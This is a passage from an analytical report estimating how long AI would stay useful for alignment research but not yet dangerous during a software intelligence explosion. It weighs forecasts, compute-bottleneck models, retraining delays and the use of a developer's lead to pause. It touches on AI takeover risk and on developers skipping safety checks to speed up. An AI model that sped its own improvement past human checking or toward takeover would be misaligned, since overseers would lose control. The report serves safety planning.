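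A lower λ strengthens the point. If λ is 0.3, because extra researchers get in each other's way and compete for the same experiment compute, the range across the three values of r after a fivefold start narrows to 4.4–5.5 months. Growth in compute would shorten all of these times. At r = 1 with a fivefold start, two extra doublings a year from new chips would cut 4.8 months to 4, even without counting the extra AI researchers those chips could run.

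### Simulating the speed-up

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put probability distributions on these inputs. They start from AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and then hold compute constant. What happens next depends mainly on the initial speed-up in software progress, the value of r, and how far software is from its limits.

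Davidson and Houlden collected several rough estimates of the initial speed-up. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28, depending on how the interviewer worded the question. A simple economic model gave 15. In that model, AI supplies 900 times as much labour as the staff it replaces, with 30 times as many researchers each working 30 times faster. The extra researchers speed up the work only 2.8 times, because they duplicate effort and share a fixed supply of compute. Their extra speed multiplies this by 5.5, because it doesn't cause more duplication, though they still have to wait for experiments. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI would probably have found some of the easy improvements already.

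They gave r a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after large adjustments in both directions to an estimate from image recognition. They put the limits of software 6 to 16 years of progress away, at the recent pace. They first compared the computing power that might train such an AI (about 10^28 operations) with an estimate for a human brain's lifetime of learning (about 10^24), which suggests room for a roughly 10,000-fold gain before AI learns as efficiently as people. They then added guesses about how far human learning falls short of the best possible, since people get little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and evolution could only use algorithms that fit inside a skull. They call this a massive uncertainty, and note that the total gain would be much larger than any gain in training efficiency seen so far. The uncertainty matters less for the window, because even the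 nearest limit is six times as far away as the top of the reference band.

A fourth input is the equivalent of λ, with a median of 0.3. They drew values at random from all four ranges many times and calculated how software would progress for each draw. In every run, r fell by a fixed amount with each doubling and reached zero at the limit.

| Version of the simulation | Over 3 years of progress within one year | Over 10 years within one year | Over 3 years within four months | Over 10 years within four months |
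|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| Some gains go into shortening training runs | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| AI's help grows gradually beforehand | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

A year of progress here means the overall progress that compute and software together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software and hold compute fixed, so software must improve six times as fast as it has recently to produce three years of progress in one. Three years of progress is three times the width of the reference band, so in 57% of the runs AI takes an average of four months or less to cross each band's width.

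Most of this result comes from the assumed initial speed-up. The distribution for it puts about a 60% chance on a speed-up of more than sixfold, which would, if it stayed constant, produce three years of AI progress in one. A sceptic about short windows should therefore spend more effort on this assumption than on whether the loop explodes. The values of r and the limits matter more for the second column, because ten years of progress in a year requires the acceleration to last.

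Their median inputs imply an even shorter crossing than the worked example. They measure software by how many copies of the AI it is worth, and by that measure it has recently doubled every three months, so the reference band contains eight doublings. If progress starts at eight times the recent pace, with r beginning at 1.2 and λ at 0.3, the eight doublings take about 2.7 months. The explosion shortens the crossing only slightly, since it would take 3 months at a constant eightfold speed.

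However, the simulation may start too late to cover the whole window. It begins when AI can do all AI research, but AI could become very useful for alignment research before then. In that case, AI would cross part of the band more slowly, while people still did much of the work. The version with gradual help doesn't settle this, because it spreads the growth of the speed-up over five years but also uses a higher r and more distant limits, on the grounds that the simulation starts earlier. Davidson and Houlden think those changes are probably why it gives faster results. The percentages also count the fastest year or four months in each run, when AI may not be inside the band.

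Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise against trusting more than one significant figure. It represents capability as a single number and does not describe how AI would improve software. They assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has in the past. That may be too optimistic if developers have to spend a lot of compute generating training data, or too pessimistic if AI finds a better kind of algorithm. Holding compute fixed makes the results conservative. But they also assume that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check that the systems are safe or assess legal risk, so the simulation describes a case in which developers make no attempt to lengthen the window.

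Eth and Davidson had not given such figures. They thought an explosion was at least "decently likely" if hardware stayed constant. The two obstacles they discussed most were the fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system. They expected both to slow the loop but not necessarily stop it.

### One worked scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a company that automates its own research and soon has superintelligence. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the reasoning behind this speed and defines four milestones. A superhuman coder does the best human engineer's coding, but much faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher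 by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

For each step, they estimated how long people would take to complete it without AI, using the same chips, and how much faster AI would make software research at the start and end of the step. They combined these estimates in a simulation with no growth in compute.

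| Step | Time with people alone | Speed-up from AI | Gap between median forecasts | Gap in the scenario where companies keep racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4 months | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 5 months | 1 month |

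If the window opens at about the first milestone and closes by the third, it lasts eight months on both paths. The timing is very uncertain, with an 80% interval of three months to more than 70 years for the time from the first milestone to the last.

The longer estimates for human researchers working without AI are extrapolated from the first step. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a company has built up 10 years' worth of research when AI matches its median researcher, and that it needs 5 more for AI to match its best, which raises total effort by half. The next step is twice as large, so effort has to rise by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If they had guessed 10 years for the first step instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years for the second, about three times as long.

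The speed-ups rest on judgement too. A superhuman coder might write code about 100 times as fast as a company's staff, but the company would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try. The forecasters multiplied separate guesses for better use of compute, smaller experiments, fewer bugs and so on, which gave an overall speed-up of 5.8, and rounded it down to 5. The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high, so they used 25. That is close to the results of two calculations based on surveys. One assumes that frontier researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their current pace, a guess adjusted down from the 60% that six AI safety researchers gave in an informal poll. The agreement between the two calculations is only mild support, because both rely on what eight acquaintances at AI companies said about how much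 faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best researchers.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* added up the times people alone would need to reach each milestone and got well over a century. Compressing 118 years into 13 months would require AI to speed up software research more than 100 times on average. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up part of a job helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time, so any task that AI can't speed up would limit the overall speedup. In later discussion, the critic conceded that the objection about Amdahl's law mostly rested on misunderstanding the milestones. They cover all the tasks in AI research, so by the second milestone no task is left for people to do. He still wanted to think more about the times for people alone. The compute that experiments need would remain a limit even if AI did everything else.

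Other forecasters using the same milestones expected slower progress. FutureSearch's combined estimates had a median of nearly 7 months for the first step, based on four forecasters, and a year for the second, based on three. Davidson and Houlden compared the scenario with their own results and estimated a roughly 20% chance of a software explosion faster than the scenario's median forecast. They called the comparison very rough because it depends on converting milestones into years of progress.

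### How the authors have revised it

The forecasters have since moved towards a slower takeoff. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the separate estimates for each step with a single model that includes growing compute. It focuses on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the coding, experiment compute runs short, so further gains in coding matter less and less and progress depends on using that compute well.

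Whether the loop explodes then depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. Under the old forecast's median settings, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 30% less time than the last. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, improvements in taste alone make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so that loop does not explode. The biggest reason for the change is a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at taste, which the team based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

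The new model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. Successive doublings become faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as quickly as the old median settings implied. Growth in compute also makes the slowest outcomes less likely, because it keeps progress going when the software feedback loop dies out.

Lifland thought a fast takeoff was more likely than the model's results suggested. With his settings, the model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it would take under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips, and because companies with unlimited labour could shift towards research that needs less compute. His estimates still leave a 70% chance that takeoff would last at least a year, and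 a 40% chance that it would last at least three.

A 2026 update from the AI Futures Project changed the model again by simulating the training run a developer needs before it can benefit from better software. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Results from a forthcoming test of research taste pushed toward faster takeoff, and Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves. According to the update, the forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. One forecaster made takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model misses, such as research steps that must happen one after another. He also capped the length of takeoff in many simulations, since AI might speed up chip production.

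The window's length may also depend on when it opens. In the December model, simulations in which AI automates coding early also tend to have a faster takeoff. Eth and Davidson had reached a similar conclusion, arguing that software gets closer to its limits every year, so the sooner AI takes over the research, the more likely r is to be above 1 when it does. Kokotajlo wasn't sure about the connection, because if automation comes late, companies will have vast amounts of compute by then, and the methods that first achieve automation might use that compute inefficiently, leaving room for very fast gains.

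Kokotajlo trusted the model's forecasts of takeoff less than its forecasts of when coding would be fully automated. In December 2025 he wrote that he did not expect much empirical evidence about takeoff speed over the following year, and that the dispute over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about any parameter's value.

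## The view that compute, experiments and hardware would stretch the window to years

A window of only months requires AI labour to speed up research a great deal. Sceptics doubt that it would, because they think AI research is limited more by experiments than by ideas. Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works until they try it, and trying it takes chips. If a developer had a million AI researchers, they would come up with far more experiments than its human staff did, but would have to run them on the same machines. They would also wait weeks or months for each new model to train, and longer if people had to check the results. More chips, memory and electricity would help, but they take years to add.

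### How far extra labour can go with fixed compute

Davidson sets out the sceptics' case and replies to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The sceptics accept that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment for a while. But they argue that once experiments are as good as they can be, progress depends on how many the chips can run. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows if the stock of chips is fixed.

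Economists have a formula for how two inputs combine, the constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, and each equals 1 at today's level. The weight α measures the importance of compute relative to labour. Davidson sets it at one half because AI companies pay heavily for both. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead.

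If ρ is 0, extra labour always helps, and 100 times as much labour makes progress 10 times as fast. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the compute term. With K fixed at 1, the pace can then never exceed α^(1/ρ), or 0.5^(1/ρ) with equal weights. Unlimited research labour would speed up software progress by at most 32 times at ρ = −0.2, 4 times at −0.5 and 2 times at −1.

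With compute fixed, crossing the reference band takes 24 months at today's pace. The table shows how long it takes with more labour, assuming each doubling of software needs as much research as the last.

| ρ | Speed limit | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 7.6 months | 2.4 months | 3 weeks | No minimum |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 8.7 months | 4 months | 2.3 months | 3 weeks |
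| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 9.8 months | 6.1 months | 4.9 months | 4.2 months |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 10.4 months | 7.3 months | 6.4 months | 6 months |
| −1 | 2 times | 13.2 months | 12.1 months | 12 months | 12 months |

A negative ρ is therefore not enough to show that the window is long. At ρ = −0.2 there is a hard limit on the speed of progress, but it is so high that, with 1,000 times today's labour, AI would cross the whole band in 2.3 months at only about a third of that speed. A bottleneck makes the window long only if it binds while AI is still inside the band.

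Even the bottom row gives only a year. To get several years from fixed compute, the sceptic must also assume that ideas get harder to find. If λ and r are both 1 in the growth equation of the previous section, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the one before. With progress limited to twice today's pace, the four doublings would take 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, nearly four years in total. With a limit of 32 times today's pace, they would take less than three months in total.

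These limits also depend on weighting the two inputs equally. At ρ = −0.5, the limit is 4 if compute has half the weight, but 16 if it has a quarter. Davidson says equal weights are probably not exactly right but are roughly right, because companies plainly want more of both inputs. They pay top researchers very high salaries, and the researchers keep asking for more compute.

### The argument from factories

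Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, made this argument in a post that Davidson quotes. If experiments and ideas are complements, meaning that ρ is negative, then AI-driven acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. How far it gets depends on how strongly the two complement each other. The researchers knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used one from elsewhere in the economy. In 2014, Oberfield and Raval estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing was about 0.7, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4. Epoch's researchers thought this was enough to end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

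A tenfold improvement is 3.3 doublings, so on their estimate the loop would slow to a stop just before AI reached the top of the reference band. Davidson couldn't tell how they got the tenfold figure. His own reconstruction gives a limit of about six times today's pace, with progress slowing as it approaches the limit. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

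Epoch's newsletter presents its writers' own views, which have since become less definite. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, judged the data and models behind the debate to be weak and called for targeted experiments. Direct estimates from AI companies have not yet settled the value of ρ either, because Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got divergent answers from two versions of their model.

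### Why factories may be a poor guide

Davidson's most basic objection is that the factory estimates of ρ are extrapolated too far. Economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. Millions of AI researchers would change that ratio by factors of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster, and AI would do all three. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's small survey, the median guess was that research would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.

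Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to 0. The economist Chad Jones suggested an explanation in 2003. If a factory suddenly has twice as many workers but the same machines, the workers get in each other's way at first, but managers eventually reorganise production to use them. Davidson thinks that AI researchers working at high speed might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That seems too quick for any change that depends on new experimental results. For instance, a developer that wanted to replace large experiments with small ones would first have to test whether the small ones predict the results of the large ones, which takes compute.

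Davidson relies more on the argument that low speed limits are hard to believe. If ρ were −0.4, a developer that added trillions of the best possible researchers today could improve its software only six times as fast. He finds any limit below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30. He says such researchers could get more from the chips a company already has by, for example, running smaller experiments, designing better ones, stopping failures early and making every piece of code more efficient. A washing-machine factory has far less to gain from better thinking. He also thinks that developers need only one good route to better AI, so they can switch to other kinds of research if some are short of compute. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

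This is still a judgement, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could accept a low speed limit. The difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 can also matter earlier than he claims. He says it matters little until total labour has grown about 100,000-fold, which may be true for the largest explosions. But with 1,000 times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2, so the window lasts three weeks in the first case and more than two months in the second.

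### Whether cheaper experiments remove the limit

Davidson also argues that research needs chips only as a means of running experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A developer with improving software therefore gets more of both inputs, even with no new chips.

In the worst case above, where the crossing takes nearly four years, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last. If each doubling also lets the developer run twice as many useful experiments, the two effects cancel and the crossing takes 12 months. So with the same low speed limit, the window could last one year or almost four, depending on whether better software lets the developer run more of the experiments that matter.

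A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't reduce the compute these experiments need, because developers use the savings to train bigger models. Josephson supports this reply in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch's newsletter about work at a University of Chicago lab. He reports, roughly, that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate.

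Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. One reader pointed out that this is less clear for a single company. A developer that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still use half its training compute for 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the final run.

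Other readers of the forum version of Davidson's post criticised the formula itself. One estimated that over about 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of around 100 million, while frontier researchers' labour had grown perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. This reader argued that if neither could replace the other, labour would be a hard limit by now and extra compute would be nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying it. Davidson found this compelling and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2. Another commenter objected that compute had also become much cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have bought more of it anyway. In this commenter's view, nobody can infer ρ without comparing quantities with prices.

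The argument from history is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Davidson estimates that the number of these experiments has stayed flat or fallen slightly, while labour, after allowing for duplication and falling quality, has grown perhaps tenfold. If labour has grown only tenfold relative to experiments, extra labour would still be useful today even at ρ = −0.4. The history is therefore consistent with either a strong or a weak bottleneck.

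Davidson thinks the strongest evidence against a strong compute bottleneck comes from a thought experiment. Suppose OpenAI's staff were aliens who thought a tenth as fast, and the best of them was only as good as OpenAI's median employee. They would probably make much slower progress with the same chips, perhaps ten times slower. It would be an odd coincidence if the benefit of faster and more capable staff stopped at exactly the level of the people OpenAI employs. A defender of the bottleneck could answer that the aliens couldn't keep up with the chips they had and so would have no use for more, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more compute. Davidson doubts this, because even slow researchers could use extra compute to search through many designs automatically.

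He concedes more to a related objection, that some experiments must happen one after another because the result of one determines the next. Neither extra researchers nor cheaper experiments remove that wait. He expects it to slow research to some extent, but he rejects the extreme version of the objection, in which returns to research effort fall so steeply that progress could never reach ten times today's pace.

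AI could also be short of experience. It can practise writing fast code on a computer, but it can't learn much there about chemistry or how to influence people. A commenter argued that software improvements might therefore produce an AI that thinks very fast and learns efficiently but starts as a novice where data is scarce. Davidson agreed that this would slow AI down, though not by much, because it could gather more data in under a year than a human expert sees in a lifetime. Copies can also share what they learn, so if a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance a step, an AI could learn from all of them, while a human expert might see ten. Scarce experience would lengthen the window if a catastrophe required laboratory skill, but would do little if hacking were enough, since an AI can practise that on computers.

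### What the odds refer to

Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He means an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware. That is nearly 17 doublings, more than four times the width of the reference band. Someone could rule out such an explosion and still expect AI to cross the band in a few months.

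Anson Ho of Epoch uses the same threshold. In the discussion under Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 post about software, a reader objected that compute for experiments would obviously be a bottleneck, since *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model both assume it is. Ho replied that the important question is how much the bottlenecks lower the chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year. So both sides are mostly arguing about an event far larger than AI's passage through the band. With 100 to 1,000 times today's labour, Davidson's preferred range for ρ gives a crossing time of three weeks to four months.

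Another reader of the post argued that the formula leaves out a limit on gains from training data. Much measured software progress may come from better data, including practice environments that companies buy or build. By the time AI can do all the research, companies may have spent tens of billions of dollars on these environments and used up most of the easy gains. The reader therefore did not expect a software-only explosion. If this is right, r in the growth equation would already have fallen by the time AI took over the research.

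### Training runs

Eth and Davidson considered training time as an obstacle separate from costly experiments, since a developer may have to train a new model from scratch to benefit fully from a better algorithm. Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025. A follow-up note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates how much retraining would slow the loop.

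A developer can use a gain in training efficiency to train a smarter model or to finish a training run faster. If an algorithm halves the compute a model needs, the developer can train an equally good model in half the time, provided the work can spread over enough chips. The note assumes that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it must double six times, because the developer uses one doubling to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

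That calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. If AI takes over research suddenly, while runs still last months, the delay is much greater. In the note's simple simulation, software initially improves about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025, and half of the training compute goes into retraining. The simulation measures the time until software progress becomes infinite, which it uses as a marker for the end of the explosion, not as a prediction.

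| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

AI crosses the reference band, a 16-fold increase in effective training compute, early in this process. In the middle row without retraining, the first doubling takes about 35 days and each later one takes about a fifth less time, so the four doublings take a little over three months. With retraining and a 100-day first run, the note's table shows effective training compute at about 13 times its starting level after 200 days, so the crossing takes about seven months. The text beside the table gives a hundredfold gain by day 200, which would make the crossing faster. Retraining roughly doubles the window in this example, most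 reliably if developers have not shortened their training runs in advance.

Training time would matter less if much of the progress came without retraining. Better prompts, better tools, further training of an existing model and more efficient ways to run it can reach the AI workforce within days or weeks. Davidson and Houlden's variant with shorter training runs gave almost the same results as their main one, partly because it spread the penalty for faster training over the whole acceleration.

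### The delay before an improvement pays off

Training is one part of a longer cycle in which someone has to notice an improvement, test it, combine it with others, train a successor, evaluate it and put it to work on research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how the delay from this cycle affects the feedback loop.

In his model, three things determine whether improvements become self-sustaining: how much a more capable AI raises the productivity of later research, what fraction of that gain survives the development process, and how quickly research gets harder as AI advances. He multiplies the first two and divides by the third to get a reproduction number, R, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. A small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and fades if R is below 1. Progress can still be fast when R is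 below 1, because a developer can speed it up by hiring people or buying chips.

The delay caps how fast these gains grow. As research speeds up without limit, the growth rate of an extra improvement approaches ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the gain can double at most once every six months, no matter how many AI researchers are working. Shortening the delay to one month would let it double every month.

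In the model, human checking adds to the delay and limits the fraction of gains that survives. Burtsev notes that reviewers, experimental capacity and secure places to run code could become overloaded as AI produces more work, but he adds that the loop can work well with people still in it. A company that checks AI-written research efficiently can pass on most of the gain, while a fully autonomous system passes on little if most of its results fail evaluation.

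Companies were releasing frontier models one to two years apart when training took about three months. If AI made everything except training instantaneous, a new generation could arrive every three months, four to eight times as fast as before. If people then spent a month checking each generation, the speedup would fall to three to six times. A developer could get around part of this limit by updating models between generations or by dropping the checks.

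A long delay does not guarantee a long window. Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, all with a six-month delay. Going from human-level AI to superintelligence took 72 years with no feedback, about 12 years with weak feedback, 2.7 years with stronger feedback and 0.45 years with the strongest. In the last case the transition is shorter than the delay because the AI is already benefiting from improvements made in the months before the transition began. If AI has been speeding up research for some time when the window opens, those gains will keep arriving during it. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths for illustration and did not have direct measurements of them, so the years are not forecasts.

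### Better chips and more chips

AI could also help to enlarge the stock of chips, which has been treated as fixed so far. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two wider feedback loops that would do this. In one, AI designs better chips and better equipment for making them. In the other, AI and robots build more factories, power plants and data centres, and eventually the machines that build those. Both could run for longer than the software loop, because the limits on total computing power are further away than the limits on what a fixed set of chips can do.

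These loops are also slower to start. An improved algorithm can be in use within weeks, but an improved chip design needs testing and then months in a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. In Burtsev's formula, gains would double only once every three years with a three-year delay and an R of 2. Unless the delays shrink a great deal, these loops will not carry AI across a narrow band. They could matter for a band as wide as 13 doublings, particularly if the software loop stalls partway.

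The blog Astral Codex Ten, which published a long explanation of Davidson's 2023 model, compares the problem to taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even if the Romans understood the plans perfectly, they would need coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries before they could build it. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that a superintelligent AI would find shortcuts, such as robots that build factories or engineered microbes. But the alignment research window ends when AI becomes dangerous, which is long before most of those shortcuts would be available.

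Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to combine all of these inputs. It covers chip research, software research and spending on compute, and lets AI automate parts of each before it can do everything. For the strength of bottlenecks, Davidson used ρ = −0.5, taken from the most similar cases in economics. That is a much tighter limit than he defended two years later, but his median time for AI to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks was still only three years. This was partly because he expected investors to spend heavily on AI once its value became obvious, with growth like that of wartime munitions production or the chip industry's fastest past expansions.

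He also gave reasons why progress might slow. Developers had been putting a growing share of the world's chips into AI, which can't continue forever. Chips might approach the limits of current technology, the supply chain is too complicated to scale quickly, and new engineers take years to reach the cutting edge. He put about a 40% chance on a takeoff longer than five years.

His forecasts were slower still when he measured from an earlier point, when AI could do a fifth of the work in AI research instead of a fifth of the work in the whole economy. He gave a 30% chance that full automation of AI research would follow in less than three years and a 70% chance that it would follow in less than ten. A window that opens with partial automation could therefore last for years, even though he expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take months. Later models that start from full automation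 leave out this earlier period.

### Chips, memory and power

Much of the physical expansion depends on a few suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the high-bandwidth memory those chips need comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Large new data centres can wait years for a connection to the electricity grid. AI labour can improve planning and raise the output of existing plants, but it can't quickly substitute for construction and specialised machinery.

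The effect of a compute slowdown on the window is easy to overstate. If software kept its present pace but compute stopped growing, the crossing would take 24 months instead of 12. If compute grew half as fast as it has recently, the crossing would take 16 months. In 2023 Davidson cited an estimate that computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, and with no growth in spending, better chips would supply only 0.4 doublings a year and the crossing would take 20 months.

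Once software progress speeds up, chip supply has almost no direct effect. At five times today's software pace, growth in compute shortens the crossing by less than a month. A chip shortage lengthens the window much more if it also slows software progress by limiting how many experiments or AI researchers can run at once. How much it slows software again depends on ρ and on how early the limit takes effect.

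Burtsev simulates a different physical limit, in which software makes a capability possible but the available infrastructure can't run it. He assumes that superintelligence takes 100 times as much compute as human-level AI and that compute grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If developers reach human-level AI with twice the compute it requires, they still need a 50-fold increase. That takes nearly 16 years, compared with the 12 years that software alone would have taken in his weak-feedback case. If they start with eight times the compute required, compute never becomes the bottleneck. But his growth rate is far below the reference band's two doublings a year, at which the 50-fold increase would take less than three years.

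In the short run, a developer can also get more compute for its largest model without new chips being made, by buying or renting a larger share of the existing stock or by moving chips from customers and experiments into training. Davidson gave this a central role in takeoffs of less than a year. A company that went from using a quarter of its chips for one training run to using all of them would gain two doublings of training compute, half the width of the reference band, but it would have no chips left for experiments or for running AI researchers while the model trained.

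## The view that developers can lengthen the window by using a lead to slow down

The estimates so far assume that developers cross the band as fast as their chips and software allow. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can instead stop improving its AI while the AI is still safe to use, and devote its computers to alignment research until a rival is about to overtake it. On this view, the length of the window depends partly on what the leading developer chooses to do.

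### How a lead becomes time

A developer's lead is the time its closest rivals would need to reach its present capability. Suppose a company enters the band with a three-month lead, and its rivals follow the same path three months later. If the company stops at the top of the band, nobody has dangerous AI until the rivals reach that point too, so the lead adds three months to the window.

Using a three-month lead to slow down adds three months wherever in the band the company stops. If the company stops at the bottom, its rivals catch up after three months and everyone still has the whole band to cross. The advantage of stopping near the top is that stronger AI does the alignment research during the wait.

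How useful a lead is, and how easily a company can waste it, depends on takeoff speed. The table assumes a three-month lead and the reference band.

| Pace of progress | Time to cross the band | Window with the lead | Gap between leader and rivals | Progress in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 months | 15 months | 1 doubling | 0.15 doublings |
| Twice today's | 6 months | 9 months | 2 doublings | 0.3 doublings |
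| Ten times today's | about 5 weeks | about 4 months | 10 doublings | 1.5 doublings |

The lead lengthens the window by a quarter at today's pace and more than triples it at ten times that pace, where the leader reaches the top of the band before its rivals have entered it. A lead therefore helps most in a fast takeoff, provided the company uses it to slow down.

But a fast takeoff also makes it harder to stop in the right place. At today's pace, a company that notices two weeks late that it has reached the top of the band overshoots by 0.15 doublings, which may not matter much. At ten times that pace, it overshoots by more than a third of the band's width. If it stops two weeks early to be safe, its AI researchers fall short of the top by the same amount. Carlsmith mentions the worry that nobody will be able to tell when AI is in the sweet spot, and it is harder to tell in a faster takeoff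 because testing a new model takes time.

The gap also widens when progress accelerates inside the band. In the earlier example where AI crosses the four doublings at one, two, four and eight times today's pace, the leader reaches the top after 5.6 months. By then, a rival three months behind has spent 2.6 months in the band and has not finished the first doubling. The lead has grown from one doubling to about three, although it is still three months long.

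All this assumes that rivals speed up only when they reach the capabilities that sped up the leader. They could speed up sooner by buying access to the leader's AI or by copying it. If a leader sold its best research model to everyone and rivals then progressed at ten times today's pace, they could close a gap of one doubling in nine days instead of three months.

### What a month of lead could buy

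In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much research a lead would allow. He imagined a cautious coalition that keeps its lead until further progress would carry a significant risk of AI takeover, then stops all capabilities work and puts all its resources into alignment. To keep the lead until that point, the coalition must leak no technology and must advance as fast as its rivals will when they reach the same level. If the rivals are going to use AI to speed up their capabilities research, the coalition has to do so first.

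His calculation starts from a model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. When training ends, the same chips can run copies of the model, which together would produce about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or 23 million in his detailed calculation.

He then assumed that 100 tokens contribute as much to alignment as one second of a human researcher's work. At 23 million tokens a second, the copies would do the work of 230,000 human researchers working at once.

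To estimate how fast each AI researcher works, Finnveden assumed that a copy writes about 50 tokens a second and that ten copies working in parallel split the 100 tokens that equal one second of human work. Each copy writes its ten tokens in a fifth of a second, so the AI researcher works at five times human speed. It also works around the clock, while people work about eight hours a day, which triples its output. Each AI researcher therefore does 15 months of work in a calendar month. He divided 230,000 by 15 and concluded that each month of lead would be equivalent to about 15,000 researchers working for 15 months.

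The division appears to contain an error, because the 15 includes the factor of three for working hours and the 230,000 does not. Counting tokens avoids the problem. One AI researcher uses ten copies at 50 tokens a second, or 500 tokens a second in total, so 23 million tokens a second are enough for 46,000 researchers. On Finnveden's assumptions, a month of lead would therefore provide about 57,000 years of human research instead of 19,000.

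The assumption of 100 tokens per researcher-second, which Finnveden said he had more or less made up, matters more than a factor of three. If a researcher-second took 1,000 tokens, and the extra tokens came from more copies working in parallel, the month would yield 4,600 researchers. The number of researchers could also be much higher. A model trained with 1,000 times the compute would see roughly 32 times as much data, and finishing training in four months instead of twelve would take three times as many chips. Those chips could run about 100 times as many researchers, or 4.6 million on the corrected count.

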